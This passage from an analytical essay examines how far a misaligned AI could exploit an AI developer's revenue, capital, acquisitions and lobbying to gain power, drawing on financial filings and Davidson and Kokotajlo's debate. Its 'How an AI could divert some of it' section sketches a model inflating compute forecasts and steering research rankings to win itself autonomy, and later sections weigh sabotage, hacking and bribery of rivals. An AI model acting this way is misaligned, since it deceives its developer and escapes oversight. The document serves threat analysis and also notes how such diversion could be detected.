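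No company is going to take in the world's entire output by 2028, so the trend had to break within about two years. It has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. At those rates, revenue doubled about every 2.3 months in the second quarter and every 5.4 months in the third.

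Growth in the run rate slowed even more. The run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, which implies a doubling time of more than nine months. At that pace, Anthropic would need over eight years to match today's world output, instead of a little over two. Three months of new data moved the date by about six years, so neither date is very reliable.

Growth may also speed up again. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose by 14 percent in October, a pace that would double it in a little over five months. But Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

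### Why growth slows

A developer can only sell as many answers as its chips can produce. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. At today's prices and efficiency, earning revenue equal to world output would take about 1,800 times as much computing power. Better chips and software would reduce that number, but the data centers and power plants would still take years to build.

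Rivals also push prices down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's growth sped up over the same months, helped by new models and its own aggressive price cuts. An AI that wanted its developer to grow rich would compete with companies using similar systems for the same purpose.

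Customers' budgets also limit growth. Anthropic reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had a year earlier. At that rate, a company that spent $1 million last year and $9 million this year would spend $81 million next year and $729 million the year after. Very few companies could afford that, and those that could would want large savings or extra sales in return.

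Many of the easiest customers have already signed up. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year. So did over 30 percent of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Further growth has to come from these firms using AI more or from others that have been slower to adopt it. Although a hospital can buy access to a model in an afternoon, it may need years to reorganize its wards and records around the model.

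Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects the company's revenue to rise from $136 billion in 2027 to more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). At that rate, revenue would double about every 17 months. Goldman earns fees from selling the shares, so its forecast may be optimistic. Even $600 billion is only about half a percent of today's world output. To grow far beyond that, a company would probably need AI that could expand the physical economy by building factories that build more factories.

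### Why revenue is not spending money

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. On that estimate, Anthropic keeps about $44 of every $100 customers pay, and that has to cover research, salaries and the training of new models.

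Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2 billion charge, not paid in cash that quarter, for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Without that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic would have made about $2.5 billion.

The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though the company spends no cash.

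Anthropic's future bills are a more serious constraint. By November it had promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so if revenue stopped growing, those 12 months of payments would use up all of it. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, and some payments run until 2045.

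Goldman expects Anthropic to spend $65.7 billion more than it takes in during 2027 and not to have cash left over for a full year until 2030. That year it would keep $33.6 billion of more than $600 billion in revenue, or less than six cents of each dollar. A misaligned AI could therefore help increase its developer's sales more than a hundredfold from 2025 and still leave the company with little free cash from them.

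OpenAI is further from making a profit. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, excluding $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. One reported forecast puts its cash burn by 2030 at about $280 billion, though OpenAI has published no accounts to check this against. Five years of losses at the third quarter's rate would total about $220 billion, so the forecast implies that losses will grow before they end.

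### Money from investors and lenders

For now, investors supply much of the money that these companies can freely spend. By the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable and says it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Goldman's forecast of heavy cash burn could still be right, because most of the big computing bills have yet to arrive.

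The listing and a private sale of shares to business partners then raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to the seven founders for some of their own shares, and the company received the rest, before fees. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. The share price rose 17 percent on the first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

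A developer can also grow faster by borrowing, which lets it spend money before earning it but gives lenders a claim on its income. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. A lease works much like a loan, since the company gets the machines now and owes payments for years, whether or not the machines bring in enough money to cover them. Higher interest rates have already made investors warier of such deals.

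A valuable company can also pay with its own shares. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could create new shares equal to 1 percent of the company and exchange them for a business worth about $15 billion. Existing shareholders would then own a slightly smaller part of a larger company. How much the shares can buy depends on their price. In October, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. After a fall of that size, a company has to issue a third more shares to make the same purchase.

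Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share that always carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Founders usually lose some control each time their company issues shares, but Anthropic can keep buying businesses with shares without its founders losing this majority. That would suit an AI that had gained the founders' trust, since new shareholders could not outvote them on those matters.

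### What the money could buy

Computing power is the most useful purchase for a misaligned AI. More chips let the developer run more copies of the model, serve more customers and train a stronger successor. Long contracts can also leave rivals short of capacity. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. Anthropic would rent most of this capacity, so Google would still own those machines and could in principle switch them off.

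Data centers also need electricity. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic agreed in September to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report. A company with its own generators depends less on the local power grid and on the officials who approve connections to it.

A developer that buys another company gets its products, patents, customers and contracts at once. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. A developer that made its own devices would no longer have to reach people through phones that Apple and Google control. Governments can block some purchases, but many deals are too small to attract much attention.

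Some deals are mainly a way to hire people. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Hiring skilled people helps a developer build better models, but it can also weaken outside scrutiny, because relatively few people know how to examine an advanced model, and a developer can offer them far more than a university or a regulator can. If a misaligned AI recommended hiring the researchers who had published the best ways to detect hidden goals, its advice would look generous and responsible. The hires might make the company safer if they continued that research, but they could end up working on something else.

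Robots and factories would let an AI-run company make and repair things without human workers. In 2023, OpenAI's start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment in 1X, a maker of humanoid robots. That is about one five-thousandth of Anthropic's commitment to Google, and a small stake doesn't give the investor control of the robots. An AI would need far more machines, buildings, power plants and other physical capital before it could do without people. Until then, even a very rich developer would need electricians, truck drivers and chip engineers, who could refuse to work for it.

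A stake in a supplier can give a developer earlier access to scarce parts and some influence over what the supplier makes. In 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The deal lets OpenAI profit from AMD's success and gives AMD a reason to keep OpenAI supplied, though a stake of that size wouldn't give OpenAI control of AMD.

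Media companies can shape what people believe about the developer. In 2025, xAI bought the social network X in a deal that valued X at $33 billion, paying entirely in its own shares. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The deal gave an AI developer control of a network where politicians and journalists argue about AI, and of the system that ranks their posts.

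### How an AI could divert some of it

A misaligned AI could benefit from these budgets without stealing anything. For example, a developer might ask its model to forecast how much computing power customers will need next year, and the model might forecast 10 percent too much. On a bill of $70.7 billion, that would be about $7 billion of extra capacity. When demand fell short of the forecast, the company would have idle machines and could sensibly use them for research. If the model also ranked the research proposals, it could favor experiments that gave future models more autonomy. The forecast would look cautious to the finance team, and the data center would look well used.

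Honest forecasters also make mistakes, and running out of capacity is expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. But a company could check for bias by comparing several years of forecasts with what customers bought. Honest forecasts should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, unless the company has asked for a safety margin. The company could also check the research logs to see what the spare machines had done. To hide the pattern, the model would have to influence the forecasts, the research rankings and the later review, and each task would give people another chance to notice.

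Few people can do this checking. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*), so next year's computing bill comes to about $13 million per employee. The company warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Here too, a misaligned AI could steer small decisions more easily than large contracts, especially decisions about how to use computing capacity the company has already paid for.

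Existing contracts also limit what an AI could redirect. If a model gained influence over Anthropic's budget today, most of next year's computing bill would already be agreed with Google, Amazon and other suppliers. The model could affect how the company used the machines, and perhaps the terms of later contracts, but it couldn't spend the $70 billion for cloud computing on a robot factory instead.

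Dependence on investors is another limit. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask how it spent the last round. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. An AI that wasted money on its own projects would make the next round harder to raise, so it would have to keep the waste small or make the business so successful that investors didn't object.

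That pressure is weaker just after a large share sale. If Anthropic adds the new money to the $131.8 billion it held in September and then burns cash as Goldman expects, it will still have nearly $160 billion at the end of 2027, so it could go more than a year without raising more.

Some of Anthropic's investors also profit from the spending they would need to question. The partners who bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, which all make AI chips. If Anthropic bought more computing power than it needed, these four companies might lose money as shareholders but could earn much of it back as suppliers.

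## Could one company outgrow the rest of the world economy?

Whether one company could grow larger than the rest of the world economy depends largely on how fast robots and factories could build more of themselves. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output. He ends by discussing, more briefly, whether a single company could do the same. He calls the post speculative and says he holds its conclusions tentatively.

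Davidson is interested in growth because it might lead peacefully to a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to give its holder complete world domination. A country could gain that lead by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that economic size alone does not bring that much power. The US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A company that owned most of the world's factories would face the same obstacle.

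### Why a lead might widen

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries' economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change.

Davidson argues that AI could change this. A country today can quickly turn extra output into more machines, but it can't quickly turn it into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Its growth rate would then rise as it grew. He illustrates this with the equation

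Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose an economy that produces 100 units a year starts out growing at 3 percent. An economy that produces 200 units then starts at 6 percent. After ten years, the smaller one produces about 143 units and the larger one 500. After 15 years, the figures are about 182 and 2,000, so a twofold lead has become an elevenfold one. Less than two years later, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period before physical limits slow growth down.

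Another of Davidson's examples does not depend on infinite output. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries go through the same acceleration, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

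### Why the leader needs more than half

These examples treat each economy as if it grew alone, but countries trade. If growth speeds up with size, it depends on the combined size of all the countries that trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and grow faster than it did. Only a leader with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them.

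Davidson thinks the United States might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the US economy also became eight times larger relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 percent to about 72 percent. This comparison seems generous, because Britain led the industrial revolution and still reached only 8 percent. A company would start with a much smaller share than the United States, since Anthropic's recent revenue, for example, is less than 0.1 percent of world output.

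No country makes everything it needs, either. Firms in several countries carry out different steps in making the advanced chips that AI runs on. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson thinks a leading country might stop trading anyway. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left, and it could also withdraw from trade gradually. A company makes far fewer of the things it needs than a country does, so a break would be much harder for it to survive.

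### Copying

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of innovations to rivals through sales, imitation, staff movement or theft. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. A rival could also buy a robot and take it apart to copy its design. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training methods that US companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

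A government could block this only with a large, coordinated effort, because its own companies would want to sell abroad. Suppose several US developers had AI that could run a factory. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the developers would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. German factories would then produce the new robots, and German firms would learn how to make them.

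Davidson expects diffusion to be a smaller problem for a company than for a country, because a single management can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. But the company needs cash to buy its first factories, and it earns that cash by selling the things that rivals want to copy. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that hoarding innovations lets a project keep their benefits to itself, but the project also earns less and may lose to projects that sell theirs. AI developers already face this problem, because a rival can buy answers from their models and use them to train its own.

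### A monopoly on frontier AI

In Davidson's account, a company that outgrew the rest of the world economy would first become the only supplier of the most capable AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and make several months of very fast progress. It could then buy up most of the world's AI chips, either because investors were impressed or because its better software let it earn more from each chip. It might also lobby for rules that suited it or sabotage its rivals. Throughout, it would resist antitrust cases in court and try to make the government dependent on its services.

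AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, so a company with such a monopoly would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview about a scenario he helped write, Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. With a single company, there might be only one such mind. If it were misaligned, the AIs of rival firms, which Christiano expected to oppose or report a misbehaving system, would be too weak to do much.

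No developer has a monopoly like this, and competition is already pushing prices down. The technology behind a monopoly would also be hard to keep secret from spies. According to the same interview, security experts at major AI developers have told Kokotajlo that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted.

Kokotajlo has suggested that the leading company could use politics to escape competition. In an atmosphere of crisis, it might persuade the US government to combine every developer's computing power in one project to beat China, with the company's own model or managers in charge.

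### The sum for physical capital

Cognitive labor can't make a car or a power plant by itself, so Davidson adds a harder condition. The company must own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival catches up. He estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion by multiplying yearly output of roughly $100 trillion by four. Using last year's output of $118 trillion raises the estimate to about $470 trillion.

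Buying half of the world's physical capital would take the company about two centuries at $1 trillion a year, even if its purchases never pushed prices up. Davidson says $1 trillion is more than the US government spends on physical capital each year. The company would instead have to build machines that could build more machines.

Davidson supposes that the company has somehow acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its lead. To pass $400 trillion in that time, it would need about nine doublings (from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, then $4 trillion and so on up to $512 trillion), or one a month. But he estimates that soon after AI reached human level, physical capital would double about once a year.

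| Starting capital | Capital after nine months, at one doubling a year | Doubling time needed to reach $400 trillion in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $420 billion | Under four weeks |
| $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | About a month |
| $10 trillion | $17 trillion | About seven weeks |
| $100 trillion | $168 trillion | About four and a half months |

Starting with ten times as much money would save the company only a little over three doublings. The starting sum of $1 trillion is already large, since Anthropic raised about a tenth of that from its listing and the accompanying private sale. A longer lead would help more, but at one doubling a year the company would need to stay ahead for more than eight and a half years.

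The largest omission from this calculation is growth in the rest of the world, which makes little difference over nine months. If everyone else's capital doubled once a year, it would reach about $673 trillion by the deadline, and the company would have to double its own every 29 days instead of every 32. Over several years, growth elsewhere could determine whether the company catches up at all. A company that doubled its capital every year would need about 17 years to catch up if the rest of the world's capital doubled every two years, and it would never catch up if the rest of the world's capital also doubled every year.

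The calculation also measures all capital by its price in dollars, although some kinds are far more useful for growth than others. A company might need much less than half of the total if it owned the most advanced robot factories and everyone else owned mostly old machinery. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time needed to acquire the first $1 trillion of capital, connect it to electricity or find enough copper and skilled electricians.

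Even in a nine-month race, a misaligned AI's goal might have to survive many changes of model. The company would probably gain its lead that quickly by improving its AI very rapidly, so it might replace its models every few weeks rather than only once or twice during the race.

### Davidson's verdict and his correction

Davidson concluded that a single company "isn't likely" to outgrow the rest of the world economy, but that the idea seemed "surprisingly plausible". The company would need its monopoly, machines that could copy themselves very quickly, and a government that didn't intervene. He thought any government would have strong national security reasons to step in.

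He later added a note that raised the odds. A commenter had asked why he used the doubling time from just after human-level AI, when AI might keep improving quickly. Davidson now thinks the analysis should start after a software intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. That explosion would have to end at some point, and rivals would then begin to catch up with the leader's AI. The company would therefore have better AI during its remaining lead than he first assumed, and more time to experiment with robots.

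Davidson also explained why the company must outgrow the rest of the world before its rivals catch up. Manufacturers learn by making things. If the rest of the world still has more factories when it gets equally good AI, it will build more machines in the next doubling, learn more from building them and start growing faster than the company. He noted that much smarter AI might weaken this effect by learning more from each machine.

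The same commenter pointed out that growth could start slowly and speed up. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, the company could take about 2.4 months to double its capital the first time and still finish on time. Davidson would still bet against the company. In the version he now considers perhaps the most plausible, it has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month at first. If its capital kept doubling only once a month, it would reach $16 trillion in six months, or 4 percent of what it needs, so the plan depends heavily on growth speeding up.

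### Trading its way to a robot economy

Kokotajlo was more confident when he and Davidson argued about this in the comments under the post. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) had already argued from historical cases that one project might gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually.

He thought one company could outgrow everyone else by trading with them. It would sell software, drugs, games and consulting, and spend the cash on raw materials and human labor. It would use those to build new industrial technology that it kept for itself, until it had a robot economy that could expand without outside help. By then it would no longer need customers, and the cash it had paid out would be almost worthless.

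Davidson replied that the company would need help from existing firms, which might charge a lot for it. For example, the company could use its AI and ASML's knowledge to design a much better chip-making machine. But ASML has a near-monopoly of its own, and it might be able to wait six months and make the deal with the second-best AI developer.

How much ASML could charge would depend on how long it had to wait for a rival developer's offer. If the new machine were worth $100 billion and ASML expected to get $50 billion from a rival in six months, it would have little reason to accept much less than $50 billion now. If the nearest rival were ten years behind, it might settle for $10 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could bargain similarly. If enough suppliers held out for a large share, the AI company would grow rich without outgrowing the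 rest of the world, because its suppliers would grow rich too.

Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML. It might hack the company, buy it in a hostile takeover, outbid it for its suppliers' parts or bribe its staff and directors. Hacking and bribery are illegal, so an AI that kept to the law could only attempt the takeover, outbid ASML for parts or offer its staff better jobs. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep valuable data on machines with no internet connection and much of their other knowledge is in employees' heads. He also thought that going to the suppliers would take months, because ASML had built its factories from many years of their output.

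They also disagreed about how quickly rivals could copy new products. Kokotajlo argued that if AI made progress 100 times faster, human engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. A six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, perhaps only slightly worse, and that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier can examine the product. But he conceded that after a large software explosion, the gap between the leader's AI and one six months behind might be like the gap between two research teams, one with 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. German firms using the weaker AI might well copy too slowly. But if building up industry took many years after the explosion ended, they would get AI nearly as good as the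 leader's in time to recover.

By the end, Davidson thought the answer depended mainly on four things:

1. How much AI software improves before its rapid phase ends.
2. How fast robots and factories can multiply at that point.
3. How long the company remains the only one with such AI.
4. Whether it can keep nearly all the gains from trading with firms like ASML.

He considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. A company that could hold back every rival for years would have much more time to build, and ASML would have nobody else to wait for. Sabotage is usually a crime, though, so a lawful strategy couldn't rely on it. Continually buying up the world's AI chips might have a similar effect legally, as long as antitrust authorities allowed it.

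### How fast can robots and factories multiply?

Most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. Even those who take the possibility seriously usually discuss slower growth than his calculation requires. In earlier work, he defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent a year, $1 trillion would become about $1.2 trillion in nine months. A quantity that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

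The doubters give several reasons. Some tasks may resist automation and slow down everything else. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services they prefer to buy from other people, a problem economists call cost disease. New ideas may become harder to find, and businesses take years to adopt new technology.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that these objections do little to limit physical production. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity, ore and machining bought by aluminum smelters. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. He added the robots and chips needed to replace human workers. He calculated that if this whole system put all its output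 into its own expansion, it could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

The present economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and because new factories can't run without workers. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. It would take closer to two years if it stopped burning fossil fuels. The first doubling would be slow because there are few robots today and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

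Binder thinks the true growth rate could be higher, because he assumed 2017 methods and no new inventions. He argues that even if one task in 20 resisted automation and people still had to do it, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people released from other jobs can do the remaining task. If that task is aligning the mirrors in a chip-making machine, a former truck driver may need years of training to be much help.

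Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's work shows that such an explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. Binder's figure supports Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year, but that is only about a twelfth of the speed the company needs. The figure is also for a whole economy, in which mines, steelworks, power plants and chip factories grow together. A company that owned only the robot factories would have to buy steel and electricity from other firms, and those firms could raise their prices and expand too.

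Recent factory data suggest even slower growth, at least at first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Annual production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, is about 570,000 and takes around eight years to double.

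Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see what a sudden rise in demand could do. During the Second World War, growth in US fighter plane output went from a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year, or doubling about every eight months. The fastest growth they list was in US synthetic rubber production, which grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months, but it started from almost nothing and had massive government funding.

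Even with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. A company with a nine-month lead could therefore spend nearly all of it waiting for its first new factories to open. A shortage of parts would also limit production. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers (precise gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb), and the world makes enough of the scarcest types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

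Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand soared at the end of 2027. At $30,000 each, Binder's example price, 10 million robots would cost $300 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's physical capital.

These forecasts assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots, so they describe the start of an expansion better than its later stages. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to do things that no human manufacturer could. He gave a probability between 5 and 50 percent to a scenario in which it designs microscopic machines, tests them in thousands of laboratories and builds them, all in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent, though neither had data on such machines because nobody has built any.

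Robotics has progressed slowly, which supports skeptics about robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant gives a median estimate of 50 years until AI no longer needs humans, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that this never happens. Six years earlier, he had seen simple delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but he concluded from such cases that physical technology nearly always takes longer than people expect.

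An AI-run company could become extremely powerful without owning half of everything. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every year, it would own $32 trillion after five years, equal to about 8 percent of the world's current stock of physical capital. To expand that much, it would need land, building permits and grid connections, many of which would depend on politicians and local officials.

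## How much political influence could the company buy?

An AI-run company would want officials to issue its permits and lawmakers not to restrict its models. US companies can legally spend money to influence both groups. AI developers and their investors spent record sums on this in 2026, and the midterm elections on November 3 were the first large test of how much influence the money could buy.

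### The lawful channels

Lobbying, the most routine channel, means paying people to put a company's case to lawmakers and officials. Federal law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's.

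Meta spends more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The table's first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from the filings and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter figure is its first-half spending of $3.53 million minus its first-quarter spending. The *Financial Times* reported the first-half total, according to the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

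| Federal lobbying in 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying spending equaled about 17 minutes of its revenue in that quarter.

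Lobbyists can get a company a hearing and sometimes a change in the wording of a rule. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and on a bill that would make data-center developers pay for the electricity they use, while OpenAI's discussed cybersecurity tests for advanced models (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*). A Public Citizen study found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate interests (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*).

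Lobbyists have more trouble when an issue becomes prominent. In 2025, Republicans added a provision to their tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The White House and the major AI companies favored a single federal standard, but lawmakers removed the provision at the last minute, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a later president could reverse that order.

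The Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that companies may spend money on elections independently of candidates. An appeals court then struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, now known as super PACs. A super PAC can spend as much as it likes on advertisements, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center campaigns against the legal rules that allow this.

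A super PAC can make an unknown candidate familiar to voters or frighten politicians who might otherwise support a strict law, but it cannot control which policies the winners back. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

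A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a nonprofit group, which generally does not have to name its donors. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign finance, counted more than $1 billion of this "dark money" in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Anonymity stops viewers from holding the sponsor against the candidate, though it doesn't make an advertisement more convincing. The AI networks' advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI, including one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies.

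Companies also help to write bills. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that much corporate lobbying money pays for advising officials and drafting bills. Whoever drafts a bill can choose its definitions and exemptions, which few voters will ever read, but the bill still needs legislators' votes to pass. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, a fierce critique of the industry, describes the Clarity Act as "essentially written by the crypto industry". Two crypto companies spent $18 million lobbying Congress, and crypto donors gave over $88 million to Trump's main super PAC. The Act still failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026, by 49 votes to 50.

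Influence through expert advice is harder to measure. Officials who regulate AI need to know how models work, and many of the people who know work for developers. In 2024, according to Time's *Big Tech Is Dominating the AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington*, congressional staff said that companies supported regulation in public but pressed for light, voluntary rules in private. Over time, relying on developers for expertise can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control.

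Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the *Financial Times* that the US government prefers light-touch signals to enforceable rules because of lobbying. But the evidence that the industry has captured the government is mixed. The Trump administration already favored light rules, so lobbyists may have encouraged a policy they didn't create. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model, which suggests that it doesn't serve the industry as a whole, although it might serve Anthropic's rivals.

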